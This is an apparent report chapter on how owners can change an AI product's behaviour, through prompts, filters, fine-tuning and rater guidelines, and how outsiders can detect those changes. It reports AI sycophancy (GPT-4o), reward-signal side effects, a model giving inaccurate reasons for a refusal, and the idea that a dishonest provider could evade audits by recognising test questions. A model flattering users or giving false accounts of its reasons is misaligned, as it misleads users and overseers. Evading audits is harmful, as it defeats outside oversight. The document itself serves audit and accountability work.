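OpenAI still had the old model, so restoring it required no training. The company says the switch took 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a smaller product could probably switch faster.

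Changing the prompt was quicker than restoring the old model, but it only reduced the flattery because the faulty model was still answering. Restoring the old model was more thorough, but it also discarded the rest of the update, including work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested these changes separately and liked each one. One was a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It still had to change how it trained the model for a lasting repair.

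### The levers compared

In the table, precision means how closely a change is limited to the answers the controller wanted to change. Some entries on staff are estimates based on the work involved.

| Lever | Lag, with a dated example | People needed | Precision | What it takes to undo | Trace for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Under a day: GPT-4o, 27 April 2025 | One | Good on the named subject, uncertain elsewhere | Deleting a line | The exact text, if the company publishes it |
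| Filter | Probably hours or days: Google's AI Overviews, mid-2024 | A few | Exact on words, poor on meaning | Switching it off | Sometimes an error message |
| Replacement by an existing model | About 24 hours: GPT-4o, 28 April 2025 | A small team | Low, since any answer can change | Switching back, if the old model still exists | Little, if the name stays the same |
| Ranking | Five months at most: Twitter's feed, by early April 2023 | A small team | Varies | Restoring the old ranking | Little, without records of people's feeds |
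| Fine-tuning | Under two months: R1 in January 2025, R1 1776 in February | Three in an experiment, more for a product | Low | Old weights or more training | New answers, but no text to read |
| Rater guidelines | Unknown: Apple's revision of March 2025 | Hundreds or thousands | Low | New guidelines and more training | Leaked documents |
| New training data | 10 to 14 weeks: Cursor and Grok, April to July 2026 | A large team | Lowest | Training another model | A release in which much else has changed |

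Outsiders know only that Twitter's ranking had changed by April 2023, so its engineers may have made the change in an afternoon. The last row measures the time from the announcement of Cursor's training partnership with SpaceX to the release of Grok 4.5, the first model the two companies built together. SpaceX added Cursor's data only after the main training, so an owner who wanted to change the original training text would have to wait longer.

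A single person can change a prompt, with or without the owner's approval. In February 2025, Grok stopped showing results that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed one employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Staff cuts like Twitter's don't fit the table well, because the delay before they take effect depends on how quickly the remaining staff fall behind.

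### Fine-tuning takes little data and is hard to aim

Training may be the shortest part of a fine-tuning project. For example, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, changed the politics of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with 200 questions and answers about economics. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same questions, all in dry academic prose without false claims, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. Training used about 183,000 tokens per copy on average. When they repeated this on Google's smaller Gemma-3, 16 training runs took about 1.3 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or roughly five minutes each.

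They then asked about subjects that the training data had not covered. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). For comparison, the researchers also tested the original model with five of the training examples in its system prompt. The table shows how far each method moved the average score, with negative numbers for a move to the right.

| Subject of the question | Right-wing prompt | Right-wing fine-tuning | Left-wing prompt | Left-wing fine-tuning |
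|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −0.22 | −0.23 | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| Criminal justice | +0.11 | −0.31 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.15 | +0.19 |
| Health and medicine | +0.02 | −0.18 | +0.19 | +0.24 |

On economics, five examples in a prompt shifted the model's answers nearly as much as fine-tuning on 200, so an owner who only wanted different answers about taxes would have had little reason to fine-tune it. On the other subjects, right-wing fine-tuning moved the model much further than the right-wing prompt, which moved its answers on criminal justice to the left. But the left-wing prompt affected almost as wide a range of subjects as the left-wing fine-tuning, so prompting doesn't reliably have narrower effects than fine-tuning.

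Because the AI judge might have political leanings, Graham and colleagues also gave the models 159 questions with two answers, one coded as left-wing and one as right-wing. The right-trained model chose the left-wing answer 23 percent of the time and the left-trained model 84 percent. The shift was far smaller on an outside benchmark built from American opinion surveys, where the average partisanship score started at 0.05 and moved to 0.01 after right-wing training and 0.07 after left-wing training. The direction of the effect therefore seems better established than its size.

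Some of the side effects would alarm an owner. When the researchers asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the right-trained model gave extreme answers in 28 percent of samples, while the original model gave none. When they asked the left-trained model to make the best case for violent revolution, it argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Both models solved school mathematics problems about as well as before, so routine tests of ability would not have revealed the change.

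A company could also cause such a shift by accident. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty examples of workplace advice, written in the style of a human resources consultant who watches for discrimination, moved it about 90 percent as far to the left as training on the left-wing economics answers did. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data cut the effect of left-wing training by about half, but that training still changed answers in all ten subject areas outside economics. With the same mixture, right-wing training had a clear effect in only two of those areas.

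Fine-tuning may also change a model's politics in a direction that nobody chose. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 examples each, all of which asked for a favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal American states, and the other learned to name teams from the South. Terry had predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative.

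Both copies changed in much the same way, with no clear lean to either side. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, but both copies occasionally answered 1. When Terry asked the coastal copy why it had rated its support for abortion at 9, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Some of the apparent political change may therefore be noise from a damaged model. Terry also suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to express opinions, which the original usually declines to do.

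Changing a product safely takes a company much longer than the five minutes of computing. Someone has to write the examples, look for side effects on unexpected subjects, and combine the result with everyone else's changes. In its account of the GPT-4o fault, OpenAI counts five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or about one every ten weeks.

### Guidelines for human raters

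Politico compared two sets of rater guidelines for Apple's AI models, one used from 2024 to early 2025 and one Apple issued in March 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Apple removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism", added subjects including diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan to a list of "sensitive" topics, and asked raters to pay closer attention to answers about Trump's supporters and Apple itself.

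Apple said the claim that it had shifted its approach was completely false, but did not deny the specific edits. Transperfect, the contractor whose Barcelona office has about 200 people doing this work, said that it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. These denials could be true even if the edits were made, because putting vaccines on a list of sensitive topics changes how carefully a rater reads an answer without settling what the answer should be. Politico itself found no change in how the model should ultimately behave regarding Trump. There appears to be no published test of whether Apple's AI answered differently afterwards.

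Control of Apple had not changed either. The revision came two months after Trump returned to office, while his administration was attacking corporate diversity programmes. Leerssen expects widely held companies to avoid trouble that could cost them money. The revision is consistent with that, though its timing alone is weak evidence.

Many people have to apply new guidelines before they affect an answer. An investigation by the Guardian, reproduced in full in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025), describes this work at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, chooses the answer that better fits the guidelines, and marks any violations. Other raters then judge the same case, and if they disagree, they hold a meeting. One rater said that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers, and that the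 guidelines changed too fast for anyone to enforce them consistently. Another rater's time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15.

Google's raters also noticed looser rules. One of them, Rachael Sawyer, told the Guardian that until February 2025 the model was never allowed to use a racial slur, and that afterwards it could repeat one the user had typed first. A document from April 2025 essentially confirmed this distinction. Google said its policy on hate speech had not changed. But in December 2024 it had added an exception to its published rules for cases where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

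Google also said that ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a new guideline changes an answer only after somebody reads the combined ratings and decides to retrain. At companies that do train on ratings, those made under the new guideline must first accumulate and are then weighed against other reward signals. Users see no change until the next update.

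New guidelines for comparing answers may do little for an owner who wants to change a model's values quickly. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through post-training and found that they generally acquired their values from the example answers in the first stage, and that later training on preferences between answers rarely changed those values. But these models were trained on popular public datasets, and the GPT-4o update suggests that a company can change behaviour at the later stage if it gives one signal enough weight.

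An owner can change the raters as well as their instructions. CBS News, citing Business Insider, reported that xAI asked its "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. In September 2025 the company laid off about 500 of these tutors, a third of the team, to focus on specialists, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025).

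Outsiders mostly learn about guidelines from leaks. A version of Apple's "Preference Ranking Guidelines", about 170 pages long, reached the press through an anonymous tip. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates two earlier versions to 23 September and 11 November 2024. Even someone with every version would struggle to trace an answer to a particular edit, because Transperfect's figure of 70 updates works out to more than one a week, and a single training run could absorb dozens of them.

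### Are prompts the fastest?

The GPT-4o case supports the common view that editing the prompt is the fastest means of control, but replacing the model took only a day or two longer. Most of that extra time went into moving a very large service to another model. The owner of a product that already has several models connected, such as Grok Bot or Cursor, could probably switch between them about as quickly as edit a prompt. Replacement is slow when the company still has to build the new model.

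Filters should be equally quick, because they need no training either, though precise times are hard to find. In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries of search results. Weeks later, one summary advised a user to put glue on pizza so that the cheese would stick. The Guardian article on casilli.fr reports that Google "scrambled to manually remove" such answers, but not how long this took. Removing an answer by hand is precise but does not change the model, so a slightly different question might produce the same advice.

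A prompt can also fail to shift a model's answers as intended. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models political personas and then a standard political questionnaire. Right-wing authoritarian personas moved every model in the intended direction. Left-wing libertarian personas failed to move the economic answers of some smaller models as intended, but worked on all models with at least 70 billion parameters. An old prompt may therefore work differently if an owner moves a product to a cheaper, smaller model.

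Prompts about style can affect substance too. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make it less wordy. The line limited the text between steps to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no harm. After users complained about the quality of Claude's work, the company ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each did. Two Claude models scored 3 percent lower on one of these tests with the new line, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

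Anyone who can edit a prompt can delete a line as quickly as add one. xAI withdrew Grok's permission to make "politically incorrect" claims within days of adding it. A prompt is therefore a weak way to preserve a product's values if the owner expects to sell the company or face a hostile successor. A change in the weights lasts longer because a successor needs the old weights or a new training run to remove it. Such changes don't always hold, though. Perplexity found that rounding the weights brought back refusals it had trained out of R1.

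### Deployment and discovery

Companies often take far longer to find an unwanted change than to undo it. Claude Code had two other faults in the same spring. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this 34 days later, on 7 April. It had told users about the change, so the delay was in deciding that it was a mistake. On 26 March it released faulty code that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took 15 days to fix this, including more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

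Users had been complaining since early March, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline with no single cause. A new owner who altered a prompt, a filter and a default model in the same month would make it similarly hard for outsiders to identify the cause, as Musk did at Twitter.

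OpenAI missed the GPT-4o fault for a different reason. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. After the release, feedback convinced OpenAI of the fault in about two days, partly because the flattery was so blatant.

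OpenAI took about four months to find the main source of a stranger habit. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models started putting goblins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 percent more often than before. OpenAI noticed but was not especially worried. It looked again after GPT-5.4, when the habit had become much more common, and found that 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin" came from the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 percent of all answers.

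The cause was a reward signal that was meant to encourage the Nerdy style but also favoured answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI had applied this signal only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit of mentioning creatures spread to answers given without that prompt. OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures even more.

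Goblins are a very easy side effect to detect, because a program can count the word. A slight preference for one political party has no such marker and could plausibly survive several releases before anyone traced it. As a quick fix for GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. People outside the company could read that instruction because OpenAI had published it on GitHub with Codex's code, as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported. They learned about the reward signal only when OpenAI chose to explain it later that week.

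## How outsiders can detect a change

Companies rarely explain a change as fully as OpenAI explained the goblins, so outsiders have to detect most changes themselves. They have five main methods.

| Method | Access needed | What it can identify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating fixed questions | The app or API at both dates | A change in answers, whatever the lever | Usually, which lever |
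| Re-running archived system prompts | Old prompts, and a model that accepts them | The effect of the prompt | Filters, ranking and retraining |
| Comparing whole sets of answers | The app or API at both dates | Any shift in content or wording | The direction of the shift, and the lever |
| Testing the model's identity | An API, and sometimes the weights or token probabilities | New weights, a different model or new serving software | Whether any values changed |
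| Archiving written rules | Public web pages | Edits to published policy | Everything unpublished |

### Asking the same questions on a schedule

The simplest way to detect a change is to ask the same set of questions at regular intervals and score the answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024, a period that included several model updates.

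*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a monitoring system meant to keep running. Every two weeks it prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and it records which pages they refuse. The researchers froze the version of each page so that an edit to Wikipedia couldn't be mistaken for a change in the model.

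Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent, though OpenAI had announced no change. The topic has about ten pages, so the rise is roughly four pages. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter showed no such increase on the same material, which suggests the cause is specific to GPT-4.1 rather than a new filter. Outsiders can test a filter separately only when the company offers it separately, as OpenAI does.

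AI Watchman counts refusals by looking for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat", but newer models often appear to comply while leaving out part of what the user wanted. Dai and colleagues don't include these replies in the refusal rate, so some of the gap between GPT-5's rate of 1.2 percent and GPT-4.1's rate of 3.9 percent may come from a different style of refusing.

### Re-running old system prompts

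If a company has published its system prompts, an outsider can run an old one and a new one on the same model, as The New York Times did with Grok. The answers may still differ from what users saw. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps with the matching APIs on identical questions. For five of the models, adding publicly circulating copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests reduced the average gap in scores between app and API only from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The prompts did make the API's answers vary from run to run about as much as the app's. Either other parts of the apps caused most of the gap, or the circulating prompts were incomplete or out of date.

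### Comparing whole sets of answers

A new owner might change what a chatbot emphasizes without making it refuse more questions. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that could detect such a change. The auditor asks a few open questions on a subject many times at each of two dates. A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then averages the lists for each date and measures how similar the two averages are.

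The auditor then uses a program to estimate how much difference chance alone would produce. The program shuffles the answers to each question between the two dates many times, measuring the similarity after each shuffle. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give averages at least as far apart as the real ones, the auditor counts the difference as a change.

Kröger and Barkett simulated interventions by editing system prompts. In one experiment, the edited prompt assigned the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention this, while the test questions covered only politics in general. Across all their experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 edited prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. It also detected the edit in all 37 trials with a version of Grok 4's real prompt that they had given a conservative Christian slant. All 37 used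 the same edit, so they are weak evidence of how the test would handle other edits to a long prompt.

The main problem is that the test is too sensitive. Earlier work on the same method found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt could set it off. The test also can't distinguish a more conservative chatbot from a more polite one, so after an alarm the auditor needs to read and score the answers. Kröger and Barkett tested only prompt edits, though fine-tuning should shift the answers too.

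Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs it weekly with a 5 percent threshold has about a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 percent reduces that chance to about 5 percent, but makes small changes harder to detect.

### Testing whether it is still the same model

Other tests check whether the same model is producing the answers, regardless of their subject. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of 31 commercial services with that of Meta's published Llama weights and found that 11 differed measurably. This method needs a reference copy of the model, so it suits open models such as R1 but can't be used on Grok 4.3.

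*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes without a reference copy of the model. It uses the probabilities that some APIs disclose for the most likely next tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) and watched for lasting shifts in those probabilities. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, including one on Grok 4. xAI did not reply when they asked about earlier suspected changes. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach disclosed the probabilities.

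A later method from some of the same researchers uses only the text of the answer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts where two tokens tie for the highest score. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should always choose the highest-scoring token. If two tokens both score 12.00, the model gives each of them some of the time. If retraining then moves one to 12.01, the other disappears from the answers, which makes even a tiny change visible.

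Over 23 days, this method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. The provider Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model, and the test had detected the switch from a few words of output.

Neither method shows what kind of change occurred. New chips or serving software can also shift the probabilities without changing any political answers. OpenAI returns a code with each answer to identify the system behind it, but these codes change too often to be useful as an alarm. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of them by sending the same request repeatedly. One dated version of GPT-4o, which was supposed to be fixed, returned 37 different codes in two months, and the other five model names they tested returned more.

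Identity tests could be more useful for products that run on other companies' models, because outsiders can compare the product's answers with those from the original supplier's API. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model tends to answer differently. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

A substitution is harder to detect when a router sends only some requests to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that one text-based test lost most of its power in such cases. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect these substitutions by looking for individual answers that would be odd for the named model. A new default prompt or temperature, by contrast, tends to shift all the answers together. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest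 provider could also recognise the test questions and send those to the genuine model.

### Archives of written rules

Open Terms Archive, a public project, saves companies' terms, privacy policies and community guidelines. According to its *Impact model*, it saves them several times a day in different countries and languages. Readers can open a document's history to see deleted words in red and new ones in green. One collection covers 141 documents from 48 generative AI services, and another covers 103 documents from 23 large social media services.

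An archive of company policies can date an edit to within hours, without the company's cooperation. With one, nobody would have needed to search old copies of Twitter's policy page to learn when it dropped its ban on misgendering. But the generative AI collection is in English, so it would miss an agreement like LiveJournal's from 2017, whose only binding version was in Russian. An archive also can't record rules that a company never publishes, such as Apple's guidelines for raters, or a decision to stop enforcing a rule whose text stays the same. An edit to a policy is best treated as a reason to test the product.

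### How many answers are enough?

Suppose an auditor draws 200 political prompts before a sale and another 200 after it, and submits each one five times. The product refuses 30 percent of the 1,000 requests before the sale and 20 percent of the 1,000 after it. To judge whether chance could explain the drop, the auditor divides it by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary by luck. The result is called z, and values beyond about 2 are unusual if nothing has changed.

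The simplest calculation treats all 1,000 answers in each period as independent. The refusal rate across both periods is 25 percent, so:

standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0194

z = 0.10 ÷ 0.0194 ≈ 5.2

If nothing had changed, a z this large would turn up about once in four million audits. But the answers aren't independent. A model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so the second to fifth answers add less information than the first. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

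design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. At ρ = 0, repeated answers are as informative as new prompts. At ρ = 1, all five answers are always the same and four of them are worthless. With a correlation of 0.6:

design effect = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4

The 1,000 answers are therefore worth about 1,000 ÷ 3.4 = 294 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, so z shrinks by the same factor:

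corrected z = 5.2 ÷ √3.4 ≈ 2.8

A result like this would occur by chance about once in 200 audits. It is still decent evidence of a change, but an auditor who tracks 50 subjects should expect to see one by chance every few rounds. The plausible range for the drop also widens from 6–14 percentage points to 3–17.

A correlation of 0.6 between repeated answers to the same prompt is realistic. Dai and colleagues ran four prompts 100 times each on GPT-4.1, which explicitly refused them 88, 100, 0 and 75 times. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.7, though the researchers chose some of the prompts because they expected extreme results. Failing to correct for this correlation is the same mistake that made hourly view counts look like overwhelming proof of suppression on TikTok.

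A limited budget is better spent on different prompts than on repeating the same ones. By the formula, asking each of the 200 prompts 20 times would quadruple the cost but raise the effective sample only from 294 to 323. Asking 1,000 different prompts once each would cost the same as the original design and give 1,000 independent answers, if the prompts are unrelated.

An auditor who uses the same 200 prompts in both periods should calculate the change for each prompt and test the average of those changes. This cancels out stable differences between prompts, so the audit can usually detect a smaller shift. However, a company may recognise prompts it has seen before, so it makes sense to keep some private and add new ones.

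### Obstacles

Companies withdraw old models, as xAI did with Grok 3. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies make many updates without announcing them, so even a model that is still on sale may have changed. Auditors therefore need to save complete answers with their dates. If an AI judge scores them, it should score the old and new answers together, because the judge may have changed too.

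Answers also vary with the user. Wang and colleagues turned off memory, opened a fresh browser for every trial and started a new chat for every question. This keeps personal history out of the results, but it would also hide a change that affects only conservatives or only liberals. Detecting such a change requires scripted users like Timoneda's. Location and language can matter too, so Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues queried models from 13 places and in 12 languages for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*.

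Most audits use the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, while most people use the app. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge how often the web and API versions of Gemini and ChatGPT restricted their answers to 100 sensitive statements. GPT-4o found restrictions in 18 percent of web answers from each product, against 9 percent of Gemini's API answers and 13 percent of ChatGPT's. Another classifier gave far higher rates, 82 percent for the web and 58 percent for the API, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size. An API audit could miss a new filter if the owner added it only to the app.

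Testing a model only through the API could get the direction of a change wrong. On a test of social bias, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower in the app (90.8 to 93.9 percent). Testing the app directly is slow, and a company's terms may forbid automated use. *Dual Standards* had to use questions typed in by hand after ChatGPT and Gemini blocked its software.

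The hardest problem for outsiders is working out why a model's behaviour changed. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent of pages in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against distributors of abortion medication. Two pages accounted for the rise, OpenAI announced nothing, and Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about the reason. Models' own explanations don't help much. When GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, it gave the article's length as one reason, yet the records contain more than 380 cases in which it repeated a longer one.

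### A baseline before the sale

Buyers and sellers often announce a deal months before it closes, as they did with Twitter and Cursor. Outsiders can run the same audit several times during those months. Audits from before the announcement are even better, because a product may start to change before the deal closes, as Cursor did.

Several rounds are much better than one because they show how often the product changes even without a sale. The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found by tracking probabilities amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, about 7 percent of endpoints would change in any month. The rate in the later study of tied tokens was nearly three times as high. Most of these endpoints served open models, so the figures are only a rough guide to Grok or ChatGPT, but they show that one change soon after a sale could easily be a coincidence.

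Comparing the sold company's model with one from a similar company that kept its owner helps to rule out causes that affect the whole industry. Serlin and Yorgason applied this method, called difference-in-differences, to Twitter's users. Suppose refusals fall from 30 to 20 percent at the company that was sold and from 28 to 24 percent at the other. The estimated effect of the sale is a drop of 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points.

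This estimate is less certain than a simple before-and-after drop because it combines the sampling error of four measurements. With 200 new prompts in each sample and the same correlation as before, z is about 1.2. The auditor would need about 550 prompts per sample to raise z to 2, or could save money by reusing the same prompts throughout.

Sometimes the best comparison is with the same model from another seller. Grok Build offers Claude, and Anthropic also sells Claude directly. If Claude started refusing more security questions in both places, the likely cause would be a change by Anthropic. If it did so only in Grok Build, the likelier cause would be SpaceX's instructions, filters or routing.

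## Disclosure rules and what they would have shown

Comparing the Claude in Grok Build with Anthropic's own version can suggest that SpaceX changed something, but SpaceX could publish the changes itself. Some AI companies voluntarily publish some of this information, and laws in Europe and the United States now require disclosures about safety, ownership and terms of service. None of these laws requires a company to tell users that its product has started to answer differently.

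### What companies publish by choice

| Publication | Dated record of changes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok prompts on GitHub | Every edit | Filters, training, and any prompt xAI doesn't upload |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Every published version | The rest of the product, and the details of training |
| OpenAI's release notes | An entry for each announced change | The text of system prompts |
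| Anthropic's system prompts | Dated versions for some models | Other versions, including those for chats with web search |
| Anthropic's constitution | None from before January 2026 | Filters, system prompts, and the details of training |
| System cards (reports on a new model's abilities and risks) | Usually one per release | Later changes to prompts, filters or routing |

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind the text. An outsider who spots an edit therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT has already changed, will change soon, or has behaved that way for months. The Spec also covers only the model, while users deal with a product that includes memory, monitoring and other layers.

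OpenAI's Model Spec contains one promise that would matter after a sale. OpenAI says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A new controller who wanted a slanted system message would have to publicly delete that promise or break it, and breaking it could lead to a deception claim under consumer law. The promise may not cover products that OpenAI builds with a partner, such as the version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government. OpenAI has also released a set of tests based on the Model Spec, which outsiders could run before and after a change of control.

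OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are better at dating changes than at explaining them. An entry for 22 January 2026 announces a new system prompt that makes GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, but doesn't include the prompt's text. On 10 January, OpenAI had reduced another model's thinking time on two settings, and accidentally did the same on a third. It described these reductions in an entry dated 4 February, 25 days later. The notes are more useful when OpenAI replaces a model. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March, OpenAI told users which newer model would continue each of their conversations.

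Anthropic used its constitution in training before publishing it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the document in late 2025. Anthropic confirmed that it was real and released the full text on 21 January 2026. The text is more than ten times as long as that model's published system prompt, so anyone who had read only the prompt had missed most of the written guidance.

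Even the published prompts are incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. It covers only Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, so users would not have found the line there that made Claude Code perform worse in April 2026.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares such practices across 13 developers. It scores each on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Much of that fall may be due to a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing some information.

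All 13 companies published a change log, but six of them, including xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, had no published policy for numbering and retiring versions, which makes a log harder to use. Two of the indicators closely fit earlier cases. One covers whether a company discloses how it rounds the weights of the model it serves. Rounding the weights brought back R1 1776's refusals. The other covers whether a company discloses the instructions it gives to people who create training data. xAI and Mistral scored zero on all 12 indicators about acquiring data, including this one. Apple, whose guidelines for raters leaked, declined to take part.

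xAI came joint last with 14 points, yet it met three of the four indicators on rules for the model's behaviour, as many as OpenAI did. An index of this kind gives credit for publishing a prompt, but it can't establish that the prompt is complete.

### Legal duties in December 2026

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must disclose | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and other intermediaries | Rules on users' content, and significant changes to them | No deadline for changes | Fully in application since February 2024 |
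| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | To the public, a summary of training content; to regulators, technical documents | Summary at release, documents on request | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on new models; from large developers, a safety framework | By release; framework changes within 30 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
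| New York's RAISE Act | The same kind of developer, if the model is built or used in New York | Much the same, plus the owners of large developers | Owners every two years and after a transfer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| European Media Freedom Act | Media services in the EU | Owners with influence over the service | Continuously | Main duties since August 2025 |
| US order on "woke AI" and its guidance | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | To the agency, policies and model documents, sometimes also prompts and filters | When bidding | Both in effect; the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless extended |

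### Changed terms

The Digital Services Act is the only one of these laws that requires companies to tell users about changes in what a service allows. Article 14 requires online services to explain in their terms how they moderate users' content and to inform users of any significant change, but it doesn't define "significant". Platforms must also state the main criteria behind their recommendations and give reasons to a user whose post they remove or demote. The largest platforms publish the size of their moderation teams twice a year.

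These duties concern material that users supply. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, so a new rule about what the chatbot refuses isn't obviously a restriction on users' content, and the company could probably leave it out of its terms. Grok's public replies appear on X, which the act does cover, but an edit to Grok's system prompt is not a change to X's terms.

The act may help researchers more than ordinary users, because it entitles researchers to some of the platforms' data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to such data.

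### Safety laws

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring developers to document a model's values. They must document, among other things, what the model is designed to optimise for, which could reveal a change in post-training. But they give this documentation to regulators on request, and the public gets only a summary of the training content. Wan and colleagues conclude that the act requires little public disclosure. A voluntary code of practice encourages firms to publish more. Seven of the 13 companies they studied had signed it in full, and xAI had signed it in part.

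A company that retrains somebody else's model may escape these duties entirely, even if it reverses the model's political answers. Under the Commission's guidelines, it normally counts as a new developer only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on 40,000 prompts, or 200 million tokens if each example ran to 5,000. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even after several passes through its data, Perplexity would have used well under 1 percent of the original computing power.

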